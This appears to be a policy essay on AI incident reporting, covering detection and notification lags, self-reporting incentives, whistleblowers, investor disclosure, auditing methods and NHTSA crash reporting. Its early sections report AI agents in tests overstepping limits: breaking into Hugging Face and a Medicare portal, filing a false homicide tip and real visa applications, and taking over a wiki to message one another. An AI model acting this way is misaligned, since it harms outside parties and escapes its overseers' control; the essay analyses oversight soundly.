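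The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, a detection lag of about 54 days. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days after that and 83 days after the break-in. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

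ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted Services Australia's time, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm that the security weakness was real. But that means the weakness was still there a month after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and someone else could have found it. A short provisional warning in August would have let the agency start its own checks while OpenAI kept investigating.

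The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Notification lag ends when the operator sends the message, so it doesn't include the time the message spends unread.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government first thought that the agent might have interfered with three other official websites, but after the government's own checks, the deputy prime minister described those visits as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An affected organisation can therefore correct an overestimate of the damage as well as find damage that the operator missed.

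The dates are less complete for the American visa forms. In another Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic reported the episode to the government. Anthropic's public report came more than four months after the May applications. Without a discovery date, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic found the problem and how much passed before it disclosed it.

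### A German wiki's edit history

Sometimes the affected website has better evidence than the operator has published. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents began using it to leave messages for one another. Its moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

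The researchers also think that OpenAI knew about it earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The timing suggests this, but it doesn't show who at OpenAI understood what was happening. In its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question and described it in research publications. Under that approach, OpenAI could know about an incident for months without anyone there deciding to tell the affected website.

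Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that new evidence pointed to a more "sprawling" campaign by its agents than the company had disclosed.

The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. A website can log a visitor's address and actions, but the address doesn't always identify the company behind the visitor, let alone the model. The AI operator's records can show which company and model were involved.

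The table sets out the main cases.

| Event | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Notification lag | Was an outside party affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (testing) | Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | Yes: servers, credentials and private code |
| Claude models enter three organisations (testing) | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | 3 days for two of them, longer for the third | Yes: in the worst case, several hundred rows from a live database |
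| A Claude model breaks into outside systems in January (testing) | Anthropic | Six to eight months | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude submits a false homicide tip (testing) | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | Yes, though the tip went to spam |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications (testing) | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, though the department processed none |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal (testing) | OpenAI | About 54 days | 29 days | Yes: non-public files, but apparently no patient records |
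| OpenAI agents post on DSEwiki | The wiki's moderators | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: roughly 17,000 posts |

In all the cases with both dates, the operator took longer to find the incident than to tell the affected party.

### What carries over to deployment

The number of incidents in testing is a poor guide to how often the same things happen to customers, because companies often turn off some safeguards to measure what their models can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during the same test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies ran these tests themselves, after learning exactly what had gone wrong, but the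 results give a reason to expect fewer such incidents in ordinary use.

The detection lags may be a better guide to incidents in customer use, where they could even be longer. A company running a test owns the transcripts, can keep them as long as it likes and doesn't have to protect a customer's privacy. Anthropic could search back to January because it still had the records, which it wouldn't have for a business customer whose contract required it to retain nothing. Customer complaints should expose some problems sooner, but two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed.

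The incidents also showed how much a developer depends on whoever runs its model to find out what the model did. An OpenAI model also reached a real website from Irregular's test environment, and OpenAI based much of its account on Irregular's investigation. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute itself reported the model's unauthorised actions on 4 August. A hospital or bank using a developer's model is in a similar position, but is unlikely to be able to investigate the model's actions as well as a security lab can.

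### Why the known cases are a minimum

Many of these discoveries followed from one victim noticing an attack. Hugging Face detected its intruder and helped OpenAI identify it. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing for an outside review. OpenAI might eventually have identified the Hugging Face intruder from its own alert on 19 July. But if the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, Anthropic might have had no reason to start searching in July.

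The companies also disclosed their incidents in stages. Anthropic reported three break-ins, then a fourth, then a collection of less serious incidents. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in in July, acknowledged the wiki in September and was still notifying affected parties that month. Each announcement may have been honest at the time, but neither company's first announcement was a complete count.

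Other companies may have similar incidents that they haven't found or published. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The number of incidents a company discloses depends heavily on how hard it looked, so it is a poor basis for ranking companies.

Suppose two companies each have 20 undiscovered incidents in their records. One searches all its records with a method that catches 80% of incidents, and reports 16. The other searches a quarter of its records with the same method, and reports four. The first company looks four times as dangerous, but only because it searched four times as many records, and it can now warn four times as many victims.

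A thorough search also makes a company look slower at detecting incidents. Finding the January break-in roughly doubled Anthropic's longest known detection lag. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, its searches could not have revealed a lag longer than that, and it would have missed the January, April and July incidents.

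## What makes an operator report truthfully

Whether a company reports the incidents it finds depends partly on what reporting would cost and what silence would cost.

### The price of silence

If an operator reports an event, it pays for the lawyers' and engineers' time and bears whatever the authority does next. If it stays silent, it pays a penalty only if somebody finds out. An operator that cared only about money would report when:

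cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for silence

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so a developer saves money by staying silent when reporting would cost more than that. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would have raised this threshold to $1 million. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so at the same odds the threshold for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €30 million.

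A fine for silence deters operators least when the victim is least likely to notice the harm. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Philadelphia police would probably never have noticed a false tip in a spam folder.

The fine may also be the smallest of the costs. National Law Review reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies cite damage to their reputation as a risk from AI. Say that publicity about an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that evidence of a cover-up would cost it another $30 million. Preparing a report costs $50,000, and the chance of discovery is still 10%. The developer has three choices:

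- Reporting publicly costs $20.05 million.
- Staying silent costs 10% of $51 million, or $5.1 million.
- Reporting confidentially costs $50,000 plus a 10% chance of losing $20 million if the news gets out anyway, or $2.05 million.

Staying silent about an incident costs an operator less than reporting it publicly but more than reporting it confidentially. The fine accounts for only $100,000 of the cost of staying silent. The lower cost of confidential reporting is a reason for California to keep incident reports out of its public records, although customers then don't learn about the incidents either.

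Money doesn't fully explain why operators report truthfully. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip although the state AI laws didn't require it and probably no one would have found out if it hadn't. It may have wanted people to believe its other statements, or its staff may simply have thought it was right. A law still has to work for companies that lack these motives.

### A lower penalty for coming forward

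In 1994 two economists at Harvard Law School worked out how an authority could get offenders to report themselves without encouraging more offences. In their model, the authority examines a share *p* of the population, and anyone it catches pays a penalty *s*. An offender who says nothing therefore expects to pay *p* × *s*. If the authority offers a reduced penalty *r* to those who report, offenders will report whenever:

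r ≤ p × s

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, recommend setting the penalty for a self-reported offence (*r*) equal to the probability of being caught (*p*) times the penalty for offenders who are caught without reporting (*s*). The average penalty for an offence is then the same as it would be without self-reporting, so deterrence doesn't change. The authority saves money because it no longer needs to examine people who have confessed.

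For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule. The authority audits 10% of companies at $200,000 each and fines offenders $1 million. Without self-reporting, it audits 100 companies for $20 million and catches about ten offenders. If it lowers the fine to $100,000 for those who report, all 100 come forward. It then audits 90 of the other 900, saves $2 million and still collects $10 million in fines. It also learns about 100 violations instead of about ten, which may matter more to an overseer of AI than the savings.

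Operators have less reason to confess when audits miss violations. If auditors overlook half of the violations at the companies they examine, the reduced penalty has to fall to $50,000. Handling reports also costs money, and in the example, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a saving only if each case costs less than about $22,000 to process. This is another reason not to demand a separate report for every blocked command.

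SB 53 doesn't follow this design closely. It allows a fine for failing to report, and another for breaking the safety framework that a large developer must publish. Suppose an incident report would reveal that a developer had broken its framework. Filing the report could bring a $1 million fine for the breach. Staying silent would carry a 10% chance of both fines, which total $2 million, so the expected fine would be $200,000. To make reporting worthwhile, the state would have to cut the fine for the breach to that amount or less. A court might be lenient with a company that came forward, but the company can't count on it. Kaplow and Shavell thought the reductions offered in practice were often too small.

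### When the operator would have to look

Their main result assumes that violators know what they did. They acknowledge that some don't, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. AI operators are often unaware of their violations, as the long detection lags of 2026 showed.

Suppose a developer has a year of old test transcripts. Searching them would cost $1 million, with a 50% chance of finding an incident that would cost $5 million to report. If the developer doesn't search and there is an incident, an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering it, which would also cost the developer $5 million. The expected cost is $3.5 million if the developer searches and $250,000 if it doesn't.

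Raising the fine for silence doesn't change that comparison, because a developer can't report an event it hasn't discovered. It could even discourage searching. With a small fine, the developer might look for incidents, repair the faults and say nothing. With a very large one, it would have to report whatever it found, so it might prefer not to look. (Searching also has benefits that the example leaves out, such as fixing a fault before it causes something worse.)

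A duty to monitor makes it an offence not to look for incidents, even when there are none to find. For instance, a regulator could require developers to review every test transcript within 30 days and fine those that didn't. But a company could use a poor detector that misses most incidents and still truthfully report that it had reviewed every transcript.

Penalties for poor records discourage companies from deleting evidence or failing to keep it. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The penalty has to be large enough, since a company facing an incident that would cost it $5 million would rather pay $100,000 for a missing log. Storing data for a long time creates privacy risks, so a preservation rule suits internal tests better than customers' chats. Such a rule also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the records.

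A deadline could also run from the date when a competent operator should have found the event. If Anthropic should have found the false murder tip within 30 days, a 15-day reporting period would have ended on 1 September, and its message to the police on 7 October would have been 36 days late. Such a rule would penalise slow detection directly. But officials would have to decide, with hindsight, what a competent operator would have noticed. A company that discovered an incident after the deadline would also reveal its own lateness by reporting it, so the rule would need a reduced penalty for companies that reported themselves.

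Monitoring and record-keeping duties seem a better place to start than the "should have found" test, because a company can know in advance what it has to do. The test is more useful against a company that ignored repeated warnings.

### What aviation does with near misses

A *safe harbour* protects a company or person from certain penalties if they meet set conditions. GovAI has proposed one for companies that report early, and American aviation has had one for half a century.

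In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

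Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the people who can fix an urgent hazard, and put the reports in a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension.

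Without limits, this protection could shield a careless pilot who files a form after every mistake. The FAA therefore requires that the violation be inadvertent, not involve a crime or an accident, and not reveal that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have no violation on record from the previous five years. Even then, the FAA waives only the punishment and can still record the violation. The ten days for filing run from when the pilot became aware of the violation or *should have* become aware of it, so a pilot who didn't notice a violation can still miss the deadline.

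A separate scheme for airlines is closer to what an AI company would need. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation promptly and makes a lasting fix.

With similar limits, an AI safe harbour could protect a developer whose agent tried to log in to a hospital's computer system with an expired password, provided the developer reported it promptly and fixed the fault. It shouldn't protect a developer that had seen the same behaviour three times and kept the test running. It also shouldn't stop a victim from claiming compensation, because the protection is meant to get information to other developers, and the victim's losses are the same whether or not the developer reports the incident.

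Anonymity would be harder in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about agents taking over a wiki might identify the company even without its name. Aviation's reports are also voluntary, which makes them useful for finding hazards but not for counting them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports of defined incidents with voluntary ones. Officials could then use the mandatory reports to compare companies and the voluntary ones to learn about faults.

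### Employees as a second source

An operator's employees can tell an authority about an incident their employer hasn't reported, which raises the chance of discovery. If 20 people know about an incident and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Under SB 53's maximum fine, the expected fine for staying silent would be up to $460,000, compared with $100,000 at a 10% chance of discovery. If fear of dismissal reduced each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that at least one reports would fall to about 18%.

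SB 53 gives some of these people legal protection. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a frontier developer can't stop a covered employee from disclosing, openly or anonymously, what the employee reasonably believes is a danger to public health or safety or a breach of the Act. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe, another law firm. Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents must receive a notice of their rights every year, and those who report a concern internally are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation.

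The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed. This is an important gap because outside firms can hold much of the evidence. Irregular, for example, built the tests in which Claude broke into real companies, and the law wouldn't clearly protect an Irregular employee who reported what happened.

Companies also have their own channels. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published in January, covers concerns about AI safety and encourages staff to report even if they aren't sure that something counts as misconduct. In September, after outsiders had exposed its agents' use of a German wiki, the company added a process for deciding what to tell the public, described in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag misaligned behaviour. The safety and alignment teams then investigate and put it on one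 of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases needing a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days
- complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, with no fixed target

The cases most likely to involve a victim therefore have no deadline. Staff can request publication, but technical staff at the company decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. This still improves on what OpenAI called "ad hoc" disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI explained that it hadn't considered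 the episode a security incident. Under the new process, an employee could have challenged that judgement, but the company could still have decided against publication.

Staff must also believe that speaking up is safe and worthwhile. In late September, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails from employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement quoted in Financial Express'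 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the company's evidence. A company needs to protect some information, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule. But the three warned that the firings were discouraging their former colleagues, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An independent body that could review such dismissals in confidence would help honest employers and employees.

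### What investors learn from company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges can also disclose incidents in the annual, quarterly and current reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Misleading investors can be expensive. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) checked how many known AI incidents appear in these filings.

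They began with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news coverage. They could match 307 to a listed American company, 21 companies in all, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half. For each incident they searched the company's filings over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
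|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, had a disclosure that an investor could connect to the event or its legal consequences. In two of the seven, Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI had such a disclosure.

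In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language was only loosely relevant, matching either the technology or the harm but not both. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. But an investor who reads that a company's AI "may produce errors" doesn't learn about the errors it has already made.

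Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure, and found no disclosures they had missed. They had too few disclosed incidents to tell whether companies disclose severe incidents more often.

The other 300 incidents were already public, or they wouldn't have been in the database, so their figures don't show that the companies concealed them. The companies may also have discussed them in press releases or on earnings calls, which the researchers didn't search. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors in that period, and securities law mainly concerns information that a reasonable investor would consider important. That may not include a chatbot error that injures three people, if the error makes no noticeable difference to Alphabet's profits.

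This method can't measure concealment, because an incident that a company hid would be missing from both the database and the filings. It also leaves out private companies, which in those years included OpenAI and Anthropic. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence that a company knew about an incident, had a duty to disclose it and didn't, and most of that evidence would be in the company's own records.

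In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI incidents to the form on which companies already report important cyberattacks. Investors would then learn about costly failures sooner and in more detail. But if the rule covered only incidents important to investors, as the cyberattack rule does, it would still leave out many that matter a great deal to the people they hurt.

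## Checking operators' figures against independent evidence

Operators risk more by staying silent about problems when somebody is likely to find out, and outsiders can make that more likely by testing operators' figures. Suppose a company reports that its health chatbot had 120 incidents last year and gave dangerous advice in 0.25% of conversations. An auditor could reread some of the conversations, compare the 120 incidents with somebody else's list, send the chatbot test cases, or look for evidence of harm in other people's records.

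### Rereading a random sample

In the simplest check, the auditor draws records at random, rereads them and counts how many the operator classified wrongly. If 1% of all records were wrong, each one drawn would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that 300 in a row were right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 records can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample of *n* records without an error:

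upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the records are wrong. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one record in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 records and find no errors. This would take one person about 63 working days at a record a minute.

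A detector can have a low error rate and still be useless if the harm is rare. Suppose 0.25% of conversations are dangerous and the operator's detector misses all of them. Only 0.25% of the records are wrong, and a sample of 300 records would contain no errors 47% of the time.

Like the operator's own reviewers, the auditor can sample more heavily where the detector raised an alarm or was unsure. Here is how 2,500 readings might be divided among a million conversations:

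| Detector's score | Conversations | Number read | Dangerous ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 2,940 |
| Unsure | 18,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 900 |
| High | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,600 |

Each dangerous conversation found in the unsure group represents 18, and each in the high group represents four. This gives an estimate of 2,500 dangerous conversations, or 0.25%, which agrees with the operator's figure. An ordinary random sample of the same size would have contained only about six dangerous ones. But the low-scoring group is so large that any dangerous conversations missed there could still more than double the total.

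These calculations assume that the auditor could have drawn any record. If the operator picks the 300 conversations, the auditor learns only about those 300. The list the auditor samples from can also have unintended gaps. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts in July 2026 left out some runs that had internet access, including one that contained a break-in. An auditor who sampled only the transcripts in that search would have missed the break-in, however many they read.

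The auditor needs a complete list of record numbers and the legal right to see it. They can compare its length with a figure from another part of the company, such as the number of replies billed to customers. The operator should fix the list before the auditor randomly chooses which records to check. It should also deposit a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered a record.

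Even a perfect sample contains only what the operator recorded, so it can't show what happened to users afterwards.

### Comparing two lists of incidents

Say a patients' group has its own list of 80 incidents involving the chatbot, and 30 of them are also among the operator's 120. The group found 30 of the operator's 120 incidents, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all incidents, its 80 are a quarter of the total:

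estimated total = 120 × 80 / 30 = 320

The operator would then have reported 120 of 320 incidents, or 37.5%. The two lists together contain 170 different incidents, so about 150 are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. Because only 30 incidents are on both lists, the estimate of 320 has a range of roughly 240 to 400 from chance alone.

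The estimate is too low when the same events tend to appear on both lists, as severe ones usually do. An operator and a patients' group are both much more likely to hear about a death than a rude answer. Suppose there were 100 severe incidents and 900 minor ones, and each list independently included 80% of the severe and 10% of the minor. Each list would have 170 incidents, with 73 in common. The formula gives 170 × 170 / 73, or about 396, when the true total is 1,000.

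Separating the incidents by severity corrects the estimate in this example. The severe ones give 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, and the minor ones give 90 × 90 / 9 = 900. In practice, nine shared incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, and severity is rarely the only thing that affects whether an incident is noticed. Treating the result as a minimum is usually safer.

The same bias appears when one list is a source for the other. If an operator reads about an incident in the newspaper and then reports it, the incident adds to the overlap even though the operator's own monitoring missed it.

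Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the records are so vague that the auditor recognises only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimated total rises to 480, and the operator appears to have reported only 25% of incidents. An operator that blacks out details can therefore make its reporting look worse than it is.

The lists also have to count the same kinds of event. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged near-harms, while the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. A near miss that appears only in the AI Incident Database may therefore be missing from the OECD monitor because it falls outside the definition, not because it was overlooked.

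Reporting can be nearly complete when several groups of people can notice an event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database. However, a bird strike is easier to recognise than bad advice from an AI system because it often leaves visible damage.

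### Sending in test cases

An auditor can also open ordinary accounts, send, for example, 200 conversations that contain a known problem, and check how many appear in the operator's count. If 150 do, the operator catches about 75% of such cases, give or take six percentage points. An outsider needs this detection rate, called sensitivity, to correct a published prevalence figure. Sending harmless conversations that resemble the problematic ones would help test for false alarms.

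This check covers every step from the conversation to the published figure. The detector might flag all 200 conversations, but a hurried reviewer might then dismiss 30 and a software fault might lose another 20 before they reach the reporting team. A test of the detector alone would miss both errors. To find them, the auditor has to be able to trace each conversation, because 200 could not be picked out of a rounded total of several thousand. The operator also has to subtract these conversations from its published count afterwards.

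The EPA checks the laboratories behind factories' discharge reports in a similar way. Laboratories that work for major dischargers have to analyse samples whose contents they don't know and report the results. They know they are being tested, so they may take more care than usual. An AI auditor can avoid this by testing through accounts that look like any other customer's and leaving a sealed list of the test cases with somebody outside the operator.

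Auditors can't use test cases to find kinds of harm they haven't thought of. Test cases also tend to be tidier than real conversations, in which a user may mention chest pain once, in slang, halfway through a complaint about work. Nor can auditors lawfully test a system by sending it real child abuse material or arranging for a patient to get hurt.

### Looking in records that other people keep

Investigators can check an operator's figures against complaints, insurance claims, hospital records and the logs of affected websites, which exist whether or not the operator cooperates. The edit history of DSEwiki, for example, let researchers find posts by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed. If a victim's log contains an attack that the operator's report leaves out, investigators can ask the operator to explain the omission.

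Totals are harder to compare than single events. Hospital records seldom mention chatbots, so an auditor can't assume that a gap between the hospital's count and the operator's is due to concealment. Changes over time are more useful. If calls to poison centres about one mixture of medicines doubled in the month after a chatbot update, while the operator reported no change in bad advice, an auditor would have a good reason to read the conversations about that mixture. The rise might still have another cause, such as a video on social media.

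Outside records have gaps of their own. People complain about harms they notice, and insurers hear about losses for which somebody makes a claim.

### Crash reports from automated cars

Car makers offer the best-documented example of these checks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required reports on crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, dates from April 2025 and covers two kinds of technology. *Driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, as in a robotaxi. A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

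| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Within 5 days |
| Other damage expected to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

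The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. This rule removes one excuse for delay that the state AI laws may leave open, though a company that never hears about a crash still doesn't have to report it. The rule also makes the two-list estimate less reliable, because a crash in the news should trigger a report even if the company's own monitoring missed it. An analyst can partly correct for this because the form has a field for how the company found out.

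In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep these terms. It expects the 106 companies under the order to file 9,574 reports and updates a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). At about two hours each, these would take 19,208 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry.

In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had filed reports "several months or more" after the crashes. The rules at the time generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

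The agency followed up in October with a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that lists about 120 possibly late reports. The agency asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, which system outages might have affected its reporting, and whether any of its data sources were still incomplete. These are good questions for any operator, since a list can look complete while a whole source of data is missing.

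The letter also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and was described in a newspaper article. Someone reading only Tesla's reports would not have known to ask about it. Tesla may have had a valid reason, and the letter makes no finding. Failing to answer the letter fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

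**Redacted reports.** NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month but removes personal details and anything the company claims is confidential business information. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla also usually withholds the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. NHTSA can still read the full reports, so the redactions mainly prevent outsiders from checking them.

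Lambert, who writes for the trade site Electrek, is matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes covered in the local news. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time. Lambert converts the time to local time, compares it with the police's time, and checks that the place, vehicle and outcome agree.

A search that starts from Tesla's own crash reports can reveal what happened in those crashes, but not how many crashes Tesla left out. To find omissions, someone would have to start from a list of all fatal crashes involving Teslas and look for those without a report. Even then, the result would apply only to fatal crashes, which a company is least likely to miss.

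The missing descriptions can change what a count means. In May 2026 Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relayed findings from newly unredacted reports that a remote human operator had been driving in at least two robotaxi crashes. In one, the operator sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. Anyone counting crashes without the descriptions would probably have attributed both to the software.

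In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. To catch the omission, somebody had to compare the report with the car's video. Comparing lists of crashes would not have caught it, since the crash was on everybody's list.

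NHTSA says it checks whether companies report the crashes they should by looking at police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Police records cover deaths well but are much less complete for small collisions. In a study of 2019 crashes, the agency estimated that police never hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that cause non-fatal injuries. A minor robotaxi crash may therefore well have happened even if police have no record of it.

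Insurance claims include some crashes that the police never hear about. In 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a comparison covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers over the same distance. These figures are encouraging about safety, although Waymo staff helped write the study. They aren't a test of Waymo's crash reports, because liability claims leave out many crashes in which the other driver was at fault. To check those reports, an auditor would need the date and place of each claim and could then look for claims without a matching report.

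The driver-assistance reports can't be used to compare companies' crash rates because they don't include total miles driven. Tesla files about 85% of them, but Lambert believes that its systems also drive more miles than any other car maker's. If one company had 850 crashes in 850 million miles and another had 150 in 50 million, the first would file 85% of the reports, but the second would crash three times as often per mile. NHTSA declined to collect mileage under the order, saying that the reports are meant as an early warning and not as a basis for comparing companies. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

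The order also leaves out near misses and dangerous driving that ends without a crash. In October 2026 the agency opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint and three social media reports as evidence, and no reports from the manufacturer. The allegation may be wrong, but if it is right, Tesla's crash reports would not have revealed the problem until one of the cars crashed.

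NHTSA also turned down requests for independent verification. It argued that verifying reports before companies file them would delay urgent information and add to the burden, and that it already investigates when it needs to. The first point is fair, but it doesn't apply to checks made after filing. Once a year, an auditor could check a few hundred randomly chosen vehicle logs from each large company for unreported crashes.

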